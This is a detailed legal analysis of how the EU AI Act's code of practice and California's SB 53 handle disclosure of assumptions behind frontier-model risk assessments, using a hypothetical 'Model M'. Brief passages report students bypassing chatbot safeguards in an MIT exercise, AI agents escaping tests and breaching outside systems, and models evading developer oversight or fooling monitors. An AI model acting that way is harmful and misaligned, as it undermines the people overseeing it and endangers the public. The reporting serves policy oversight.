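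Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu aren't on the list of signatories either, but that doesn't show that they refused.

The list is a poor guide to who files Model Reports, because many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's FAQ, companies may sign the safety chapter even if they neither develop nor plan to develop such a model.

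Companies have some reason to sign. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that those that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories get, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company might still prefer not to sign, because it would then have to send the AI Office a Model Report only on request.

The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on enforcement, explains that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. People who modify an open model, for instance by training away its refusals, become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The original developer's documentation may then be the only official account of what the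 model can do without its safeguards, so the developer's assumptions about those safeguards matter.

### Who reads the report

Under Measure 7.7, signatories give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to them. They must send an updated report within five business days of confirming the update. The Office can therefore see in full whatever a developer wrote in its report about its assumptions.

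Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, which protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page explains that this is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

Businesses that build products on a model receive separate documentation under Article 53, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. They have no right to the Model Report. A hospital software company that used Model M might learn that the model was unreliable on drug doses but nothing about how its developer assessed the risk from biological weapons.

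Under Measure 10.2, signatories have to publish only a summarised version of each Model Report, and only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make the mitigations less effective. They do not have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

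A summary of Model M might state only that the developer found a low risk of biological misuse and had installed filters and account monitoring. That would probably satisfy Measure 10.2, but a reader wouldn't know whether "low" depended on the filters or which attackers the rating covered. Under the measure, the developer also makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary.

Some details in a full report, such as which step in growing a pathogen Model M helped with most, would be dangerous to publish. Others, such as test questions and security designs, have commercial value. Developers may also write more frankly when they know competitors and journalists won't read the report.

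The drawback is that outsiders can't challenge the developer's assumptions. Officials can, but they must cover many models and may lack specialists in a particular field. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget apparently inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

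Trade secrecy claims can also make it harder for officials to enforce the rules, even though Article 78 already protects legitimate secrets (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the three assumptions than for the details around them. Suppose Model M's developer published this sentence:

> We considered people with no laboratory training, using the public chat product with its filters on.

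An attacker would learn no technique from the sentence. A trained team might learn that nobody had tested the model on people like them, but they could find out whether the model was useful by trying it. Few developers could claim that the sentence revealed a trade secret. The removals that Measure 10.2 allows would therefore rarely justify hiding the assumptions, but developers can usually leave them out anyway because the measure doesn't require them.

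### What the Commission can do about an incomplete report

The Commission's powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the market. It does not have to use them in order, although some depend on earlier steps.

Enforcement will usually start with a request for information. *Article 91*, on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it seeks, the deadline, and the fines for a bad answer. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to make a request.

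This power could fill most of the gaps in the Code. An official who found that Model M's report rated the biological risk "moderate" without naming an attacker could send the developer a question such as this:

> For each estimate of biological risk, state how much training, funding and time you assumed the people misusing the model would have, how they would get access to it, and which safeguards were active.

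The developer would then have a specific legal duty to state all three assumptions, whether or not it had signed the Code. It might object that they were not "necessary" for assessing compliance, but that objection would be weak, since an official can't judge whether a company has properly assessed a systemic risk without knowing whom the assessment covers. The bigger limitation is that someone at the Commission must notice the gap and decide to ask.

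If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

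An evaluation could test a developer's assumptions, not just reveal them. The AI Office could, for instance, give Model M more tools and computing time than the developer did, or recruit experienced microbiologists where the developer recruited students. Access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would matter a great deal, because an evaluation through an ordinary customer account would only repeat the weakest kind of test a developer might run. The article doesn't mention such versions, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them.

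The Commission can also request corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page divides them into three kinds: steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigation measures, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. (Article 54 concerns the representatives that providers from outside the EU must appoint.)

The first kind of request does not cover Article 55, so the Commission's options for dealing with an unstated assumption depend on which article the developer breached. If Model M's developer had left its adversarial testing out of its technical documentation, the Commission could request a correction, because the documentation duty and Annex XI come under Article 53. If the documentation was complete but the risk assessment had ignored trained attackers, the failure would come under Article 55. The Commission could request mitigation measures only after an evaluation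 under Article 92 had raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Withdrawal has no such precondition, but the Commission would have difficulty showing that withdrawing a model over a missing description was necessary and appropriate.

Finally, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

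A provider risks a fine if it infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, fails to comply with a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. Point (1)(b) also covers a provider that ignored a request for information "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

It is unclear whether that last phrase covers a Model Report that a signatory sends without being asked. It seems to cover only replies to requests under Article 91, because it appears in the same point as those requests, and Article 91 requires each request to warn about fines for exactly these three faults. On that reading, the Commission couldn't fine Model M's developer under point (1)(b) merely because its original Model Report left out the attacker. It would have to show a breach of Article 53 or 55. If the word "or" instead introduces a separate offence, any misleading report to the Commission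 would count.

The rules are much clearer once the Commission has requested information. If it asks what training and funding the developer assumed an attacker would have, and the developer describes only its filters, the answer is incomplete. A developer that tested only novices but replied that it had considered "a range of malicious actors" would be giving a misleading answer. If a developer truthfully replied that it never decided who the attacker was, the answer would be complete and point (1)(b) wouldn't apply, but the Commission could use it as evidence that the developer hadn't properly assessed the risk.

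For this reason, a request for information is probably the best way to obtain omitted assumptions, but its effectiveness depends on the wording. A request for "your risk assessment for Model M" might produce the same vague document, and the developer could fairly argue that it had supplied what the Commission asked for.

Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account a company's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether those commitments should reduce the fine. A signatory that had kept its promises would have a good case for leniency. The case would be weaker for a signatory that had promised a full report and sent a vague one.

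### Enforcement since August 2026

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate or fine providers for the first year after the obligations took effect. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted procedural rules for enforcement and model evaluations on 20 July 2026. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August. A separate EU law has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. When the postponement was still a proposal, Lawfare's analysis found that it would not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

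The first requests for information went out within weeks, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the news became public. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

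The number of companies that received questions about safety is less certain. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives a total of more than 30 companies for both subjects, while Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about their safety and security measures. Mondaq's account is the most detailed, and it fits the report in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* of many requests about copyright, so the safety requests may have gone to a much smaller group. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

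The AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. That title could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about AI systems, the products built on models, but they risk a fine if they answer incorrectly. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not treat "simple" requests differently and provides that the company "shall supply" the information. A model provider that treated the request as optional would be taking a considerable risk.

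Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Of the subjects Mondaq lists, external evaluations are the most likely to reveal assumptions about attackers and safeguards, because a developer can hardly describe an evaluation without explaining what the evaluators tested.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called on AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It could use these to check a claim about Model M without relying on the developer's choice of attacker.

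Other people can now alert the Commission to problems. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The whistleblower tool is likely to be more useful for revealing unstated assumptions, because an employee may know that the developer tested Model M only on novices. Business customers never see the Model Report and would rarely find this out.

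Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests in mid-October, and stressed that a request alone does not establish a breach. Some of the models concerned may also still be within the transitional period for models released before August 2025.

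## What must a California transparency report say about how risk was assessed?

A large developer that releases a frontier model in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. SB 53 doesn't require those summaries to describe the attacker the developer had in mind, how that attacker would reach the model, or whether the safeguards were on during testing. A developer has a clear duty to disclose these details only if its own framework promises them.

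Legislators knew they were leaving the reports' contents open. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. The grades in the table are for subdivision (c), which covers the transparency report. A developer can also impose a duty on itself in any row through its own framework.

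| Assumption | Closest clauses | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | (c)(2)(A) and (B) | Weak indirect duty at most |
| Access conditions | (c)(1)(F) and (G) | Express for intended uses and general restrictions, none for an attacker's access |
| Safeguard status | (c)(2)(B) and (D) | Weak indirect duty at most |

### The seven items every frontier developer publishes

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must contain:

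- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its uses.

Only the last two items come close to describing the conditions of access. Model M's developer might write that it intends the model for research, writing and programming, and that its terms prohibit work on weapons. A reader would learn how the developer wants customers to behave, but someone planning a biological attack would ignore the terms. A condition on access would be more informative, such as a statement that customers can use Model M only through a monitored service. But the words "generally applicable" seem to exclude special terms for particular customers, so the report needn't mention that vetted cybersecurity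 companies get a version that refuses less.

A developer may also be able to widen access to a model without publishing a new report. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes publishing its weights. Suppose Model M's developer sells access through a chat product in January and publishes the unchanged weights in June. The developer could argue that it owes no second report because the model is neither new nor modified, although anyone can now run Model M without the developer's filters. The developer also has considerable influence over which modifications require a new report, because its framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough.

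A frontier developer that doesn't meet the revenue threshold for a large developer has to report only these seven items. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected to this in September 2025. They argued that small companies can also build risky models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

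### The four summaries a large developer adds

A large developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it conducted under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model.

Model M's developer could cover all four in a short paragraph:

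> We assessed Model M for catastrophic risk using automated tests and expert review. The model did not reach our threshold for biological weapons. One outside organisation tested it for two weeks. We applied the safeguards our framework requires.

Someone reading this wouldn't know whether the threshold concerned novices or trained teams, or whether the outside organisation had more than an ordinary customer account. The last sentence shows that the released model has safeguards, but not whether the testers worked with them.

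An official could object that this is too thin to count as a summary, but the developer would have the better argument, at least about the attacker's exact skill and resources. The official could argue that a summary should convey the main points of the original, and that who took part is a main point of any study of how much a model helps people. The official could also cite the legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. However, findings don't impose duties, and section 22757.12 doesn't set a minimum level of detail. It also has no equivalent of the EU Code's requirement to include any information relevant to understanding the results.

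In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, its writer is more hopeful and thinks the law probably does require developers to give sufficiently detailed information about catastrophic risk, though this depends on how the state implements it.

The first summary covers only assessments under the developer's framework. Suppose the framework provided for tests with novices, and a separate research team at the company tested Model M with experienced microbiologists. The summary might not have to include the microbiologist study, but leaving it out could still violate the Act's ban on materially misleading statements.

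When a developer uses a system card as its transparency report, the card must contain the required information, but that information can be spread over a long document, and the Act doesn't require the developer to label it. System cards often contain far more than four short summaries, so readers may learn more from one than from a report containing only what the Act requires. But the extra material is voluntary, so a developer could drop it from the next card.

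Paragraph (c)(4) encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practices in these disclosures but does not require them to. Even if every other company started stating what kind of attacker it assumes, Model M's developer could leave this out without breaching this subdivision.

### What the definition of catastrophic risk assumes

A large developer has to summarise only its assessments of "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term limits what the report must cover. The definition sets thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and includes some assumptions about attackers.

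For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model must provide "expert-level assistance". This phrase describes the quality of the help, which could go to a student or a professional. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's explanation fits novices better. In its September analysis, the committee noted that the listed abilities would previously have required expert-level knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could combine that information and guide the user through making one.

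The committee also described a classroom exercise at MIT on whether chatbots could help people without specialist training to create pandemic pathogens. Within an hour, the students had got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. The exercise is evidence about finding dangerous pathogens, which is much easier than making them. But in its short account, the committee explained who the imagined attackers were, how they got access to the models and what happened to the safeguards, which is more than a transparency report has to disclose.

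Whether Model M would "materially contribute" to an attack depends on the attacker, since a beginner may gain far more from expert guidance than a trained team would. A developer therefore has to assume some kind of attacker to apply the definition, though it isn't required to tell anyone which kind.

For cyberattacks, the definition covers only attacks that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a skilled hacker uses Model M to write malicious code and directs every step, the attack seems to fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it does. If the hacker only chooses a target and leaves the model to work alone for two days, the attack is probably covered, although someone might argue that choosing the target was meaningful human intervention. An earlier draft also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack". The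 trade groups objected that this would include abilities that ordinary software already had, and the enacted text omits the phrase.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident". The earlier draft added "scheme, or course of conduct", so it might have covered an attacker who used Model M to poison 20 people in each of three cities, while the Act might not.

The exclusion covers only information that is available in substantially similar form outside foundation models. It follows advice from experts whom Governor Newsom had asked to study frontier AI. They recommended focusing on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. Model M's developer can therefore disregard a recipe that is already in a textbook, but it can't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same recipe.

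The exclusion is harder to apply when the information is public but scattered. A microbiologist might assemble it from 30 papers in a week, while a beginner might never understand them. The developer could argue that, for the microbiologist, Model M's clear, step-by-step version was "substantially similar" to what was already public, but that argument would be weak for the beginner. So if the developer excluded some of Model M's answers on this ground, its report would again depend on an unstated assumption about who the attacker is.

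The definition also includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, which presumably covers theft of the weights. The developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, but the Act, unlike the EU Code, doesn't require it to specify what kinds of thieves its security should stop.

### Promises in the framework

The Act lists ten subjects for a large developer's framework, and for each one, the developer describes how it "approaches" the matter. Four are especially relevant here:

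- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- the mitigations it applies based on its assessments;
- its review of the assessments and mitigations before it decides to release a model;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations.

None of these requires a developer to name an attacker, an access level or a safeguard status. It could write that it sets thresholds in consultation with experts and tests its models thoroughly. But if it writes something more specific, it takes on a self-imposed duty. Suppose Model M's developer published this:

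> Before release, we will test a version of the model without refusals on people with basic scientific training, and we will report the results separately for that version.

It would then have to run the test and report the results in that form. If it had promised only to run the test, the report would still need to summarise the assessment, but could do so briefly. A reader might then have to work out from the framework what the report's conclusion meant.

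Such details are probably most likely to appear in thresholds. The committee's earlier analysis for a 16 July hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), discussed two examples from 2025. OpenAI wrote in a system card that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk threshold". Google described a threshold for models that significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks and reduce the cost or resources needed for them at least tenfold.

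If a framework uses OpenAI's wording, a report that a model is below the threshold is a claim about novices. Google's wording specifies how large the effect must be but not whose costs would fall, and a tenfold saving for a lone hacker is very different from a tenfold saving for a government. The committee wanted developers to publish thresholds partly so that outside experts could test models against them. That would be difficult with either wording, because the experts would need to know what the developer counted as a novice or a typical attack.

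The duty to comply with the framework may also make developers more cautious about what they promise. In July 2025, the trade groups argued that a published protocol shouldn't tie a developer to a particular mitigation when a better one becomes available. A vague framework avoids that problem and gives the state less to enforce. The legislature nevertheless strengthened the duty by adding "comply with" to the July draft, which had required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol.

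### What earlier drafts required

The July draft, including the amendments the bill's author had agreed on with the committee, would have produced much more informative reports. It called the framework a "safety and security protocol".

| July 2025 draft with committee amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|
| Describe testing procedures "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds, mitigations and outside assessments |
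| State how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No equivalent |
| Publish the results and explain why the evidence leads to them | Summarise the assessments and results |
| Disclose the time and extent of third parties' access before release, their independence, and any constraints on them | Summarise the extent of third-party involvement |
| Explain the decision to release the model and any limitations in the assessments behind it | No equivalent for individual models |
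| Publish assessments of risk from internal use | Send confidential summaries to a state office |

The draft didn't list the three assumptions either, but it would have created strong indirect duties to disclose them. If Model M's developer had tested only first-year students, it would have had to explain why that evidence supported a claim about "anyone", and the absence of trained scientists would have been an obvious limitation. To say whether outsiders could reproduce its tests, the developer would almost certainly have had to consider which version of the model and which tools they would need.

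The committee's September analysis listed the simpler disclosures among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In July, the trade groups had called the disclosures "far too specific" and said that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices was almost like a bank posting its security camera locations online. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill demanded an impractical amount of planning for every conceivable misuse scenario.

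The comparison with a bank is persuasive for security systems, but, as with the EU's Model Reports, the case for secrecy is much weaker for the three assumptions. The trade groups themselves quoted advice from Newsom's expert group that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security but should be careful with concrete vulnerabilities.

Chamber of Progress's complaint is stronger, because developers can't plan for every attacker and some scenarios are far-fetched. Requiring developers to state which attackers they considered would avoid this problem, because they could still consider as few as they liked.

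The bill was already open-ended before these late changes. Committee staff wrote in July that it prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans, and supporters presented this as a strength. Anthropic, for example, welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. It argued that SB 53 would formalise what leading companies already did and reduce their incentive to cut back on disclosure to compete. The enacted text requires a large developer to publish some summary of risk, but a company could still publish much less than it does now.

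### Redactions

A developer that redacts its framework or transparency report for a permitted reason, such as protecting trade secrets, must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as that reason allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules apply only to information that the developer has put in the document. Suppose a draft of Model M's report describes the attacker as a trained team with a laboratory, and the developer redacts that description before publication. Readers will see that something is missing and get some explanation. If the developer never mentions an attacker, it has redacted nothing, so the rules don't require it to explain the omission or keep an unredacted version. A developer that wants to avoid questions therefore does better to leave an assumption out than to redact it.

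In September 2025, the trade groups were still objecting to the duty to justify redactions. They argued that the Act should not require developers to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information. Developers are already mostly free to leave out their assumptions about attackers, because the four summaries don't clearly require them.

### Reports on internal use

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the greatest risks may appear before there is a transparency report. Subdivision (d) covers this period by requiring large developers to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify the office in writing. Cal OES also accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents.

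The three assumptions differ for internal use. The person misusing Model M might be an employee, or there might be no human attacker, because the Act expressly includes the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Access might mean a version that doesn't refuse requests and is connected to the company's code and computers. The relevant safeguards would include monitoring staff and the model's actions.

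The Act doesn't require the summaries to cover any of this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information developers should disclose about internal deployments. They proposed questions that would fill much of the gap, including:

- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are;
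- how long the models work without human direction;
- which uses the company prohibits;
- which safeguards are in place, and how the company has tested them, for example by trying to make a model fool its monitors.

The last question matters because a statement that monitoring is in place is weak evidence that it works. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

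They acknowledge that detailed answers could expose a company's research strategy or help someone evade its safeguards, and suggest publishing general summaries while giving regulators the sensitive details in private. California already has a private channel, set up by section 22757.13. That section requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries, and it gives the office no power to ask developers follow-up questions about the summaries.

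The office must limit access to these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The clause that allows this sharing doesn't mention the summaries, nor does the clause requiring the office to produce an annual anonymised report on incidents. If a developer's summary assumed that no employee would misuse Model M, a few officials might be the only outsiders able to notice.

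## Can a California report break the law by leaving an assumption out?

Leaving an assumption out can probably break the law, but only when the omission makes something else in the report misleading. SB 53 bans misleading statements, and a short claim like "Model M does not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon" can mislead readers if the developer doesn't say what it assumed about the attacker, the access or the safeguards. The law doesn't ban the omission itself. No court appears to have decided how far the ban on misleading statements extends.

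### The ban on misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e), in AGORA's copy of the Act, covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When such a company describes how dangerous its models are, or what it is doing to manage catastrophic risk, it may not say anything "materially false or misleading". The section also prohibits large developers from making such statements about how they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The wording isn't limited to transparency reports, so it seems to cover blog posts, interviews and the confidential summaries that developers send to Cal OES.

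Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If Model M's testers spent one afternoon on it and sincerely concluded that it was harmless, the developer could claim good faith but would struggle to show its statement was reasonable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exemption among the late changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

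The Act doesn't define "materially". In US securities law, which has the most developed rules on misleading statements by companies, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. A California court could apply the same test to a reasonable reader of a transparency report, but would have to decide who that reader is. A biosecurity researcher would notice if a claim about Model M didn't state the status of its safeguards and would be suspicious of it, while a customer or a legislator would probably take the claim at face value. The Act's findings mention giving accurate information to "the government and the public", which supports using the less expert reader as the standard.

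### Half-truths and silence

Securities law also distinguishes misleading people from telling them nothing. Rule 10b-5(b), a federal regulation against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company could break this rule through silence alone.

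Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that would take effect in 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss it in its public offering documents. In 2018, the company announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that federal disclosure rules had required Macquarie to report the trend.

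The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the disclosure. A half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification, can breach it. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert, which is true but misleading.

Many claims about catastrophic risk, such as a rating of "low", are opinions. In an earlier case, *Omnicare* (2015), the Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that rates Model M's biological risk "low" without having consulted a biologist would be in much the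 same position. But the Court also said that a company needn't disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion.

### Three versions of the claim about Model M

Applying this distinction to SB 53 is an analogy that no court has confirmed. If a court accepted it, the outcome would depend on how Model M's developer had worded its report. Suppose tests showed that the model helped novices little with its filters on but considerably with them removed.

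In one version, the developer states its assumptions and claims only that Model M, with its filters on and its accounts monitored, doesn't significantly help an untrained person working alone. The claim is true and a reader can see its limits, so it is very unlikely to breach the ban. It would still be lawful if the developer had never considered a trained team. But the developer could get into trouble for statements outside the report, such as a blog post that links to it and says Model M "cannot be used to make biological weapons".

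In another version, the developer omits the assumptions and publishes the short sentence about "anyone". The best argument for a breach is that readers will take the sentence as a claim about Model M itself, when it holds only while the filters work. The developer could answer that its report describes a product that everyone knows has filters, which customers can't switch off. That is a reasonable answer if people can reach Model M only through the developer's own service. It fails if the developer also publishes the weights, because the sentence is then false for anyone who runs the model without the filters.

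The good-faith exemption also gives developers a small incentive not to test their models without filters. A developer that had seen the results of such tests and left them out of its report would find it hard to claim good faith. One that had never run the tests could do so more easily, and would have to argue only that its statement was reasonable. If a developer's framework promises tests without safeguards, much of that incentive disappears, because skipping them would be a separate breach.

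In the last version, the report doesn't mention biological weapons. On the securities analogy, this is a pure omission, not a misleading statement. But a large developer's report must summarise any assessment of biological risk done under its framework, so leaving the summary out would be a breach whether or not it misled anyone. If the developer had done no assessment, the Attorney General would need to find a promise in its framework to do one. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to publish summaries, so its silence would probably be lawful.

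A report can also make a claim about a risk without naming it. If it stated, "We assessed Model M for catastrophic risk and found no cause for concern", readers would naturally take that claim to include biological weapons.

### Would a Californian court accept the analogy?

The strongest reason to think that leaving out an assumption can break the law is that SB 53 prohibits "misleading" statements as well as "false" ones. "Misleading" presumably covers something that "false" does not, most obviously a statement that is accurate but incomplete. California law already treats half-truths this way in other settings. Under the state's Civil Code, deceit includes giving someone facts that are likely to mislead because another fact is missing. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had warmly recommended a former colleague and allegedly left out complaints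 of sexual misconduct against him. The California Supreme Court treated the letters as misleading half-truths and allowed a claim by a student whom he allegedly assaulted at his next school. The case concerned a risk of physical harm to people who had never read the letters, so it is closer to SB 53 than a case about a fall in a share price. The legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

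A developer would have good arguments that leaving an assumption out doesn't break the law. Rule 10b-5(b) expressly covers omissions that make a statement misleading, while section 22757.12(e) doesn't mention omissions. The US Supreme Court was interpreting a federal rule about investors, so its decision doesn't bind a California court interpreting a state law about public safety. Courts also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly when the wording is unclear.

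The legislature dropped the July 2025 draft's duty to explain an assessment's limitations, which is the biggest difficulty for the Attorney General. A developer could argue that a court shouldn't restore that duty through the ban on misleading statements. This is a strong argument against a general duty to list limitations, but a much weaker defence of the sentence about "anyone", because dropping the duty to disclose a limitation doesn't permit a developer to make a claim that the limitation contradicts.

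A court would probably accept some form of the half-truth argument, at least when a report doesn't say whether safeguards were on, because the sentence could then mean two very different things. The Attorney General would have a better case over a missing "with its filters on" than over a missing budget or number of months.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Under section 22757.15, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it:

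- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the Act;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, the cut reduced the maximum for one violation from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. The Act doesn't define a single violation, so it's unclear whether a misleading sentence that appears in a transparency report, a blog post and a letter to Cal OES counts as one violation or three.

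The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers, but the section doesn't provide a penalty for them. The Attorney General would have to rely on some other law to punish them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act doesn't create a private right to sue over a misleading report, but it preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so it doesn't clearly exclude every private claim. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts often let people use it to sue over breaches of laws that they can't enforce directly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking law after Congress had repealed that law's own right to sue. Someone who paid for Model M because of a misleading safety claim might bring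 a similar claim. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and they can obtain only an injunction and the return of what they paid. A person injured in an attack would need a different claim, such as negligence.

A developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who tells the Attorney General about a suspected breach. The employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a law-firm summary, describes legal fees as available to any successful plaintiff under the measure, but the enacted text provides them only in the section on whistleblowers.

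As with the EU's whistleblower tool, an insider may know what a report leaves out. The person who recruited Model M's test participants could tell the Attorney General that a claim about "anyone" was based on tests of first-year students. But the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, and developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

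The first public accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had broken a promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch that OpenAI was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold.

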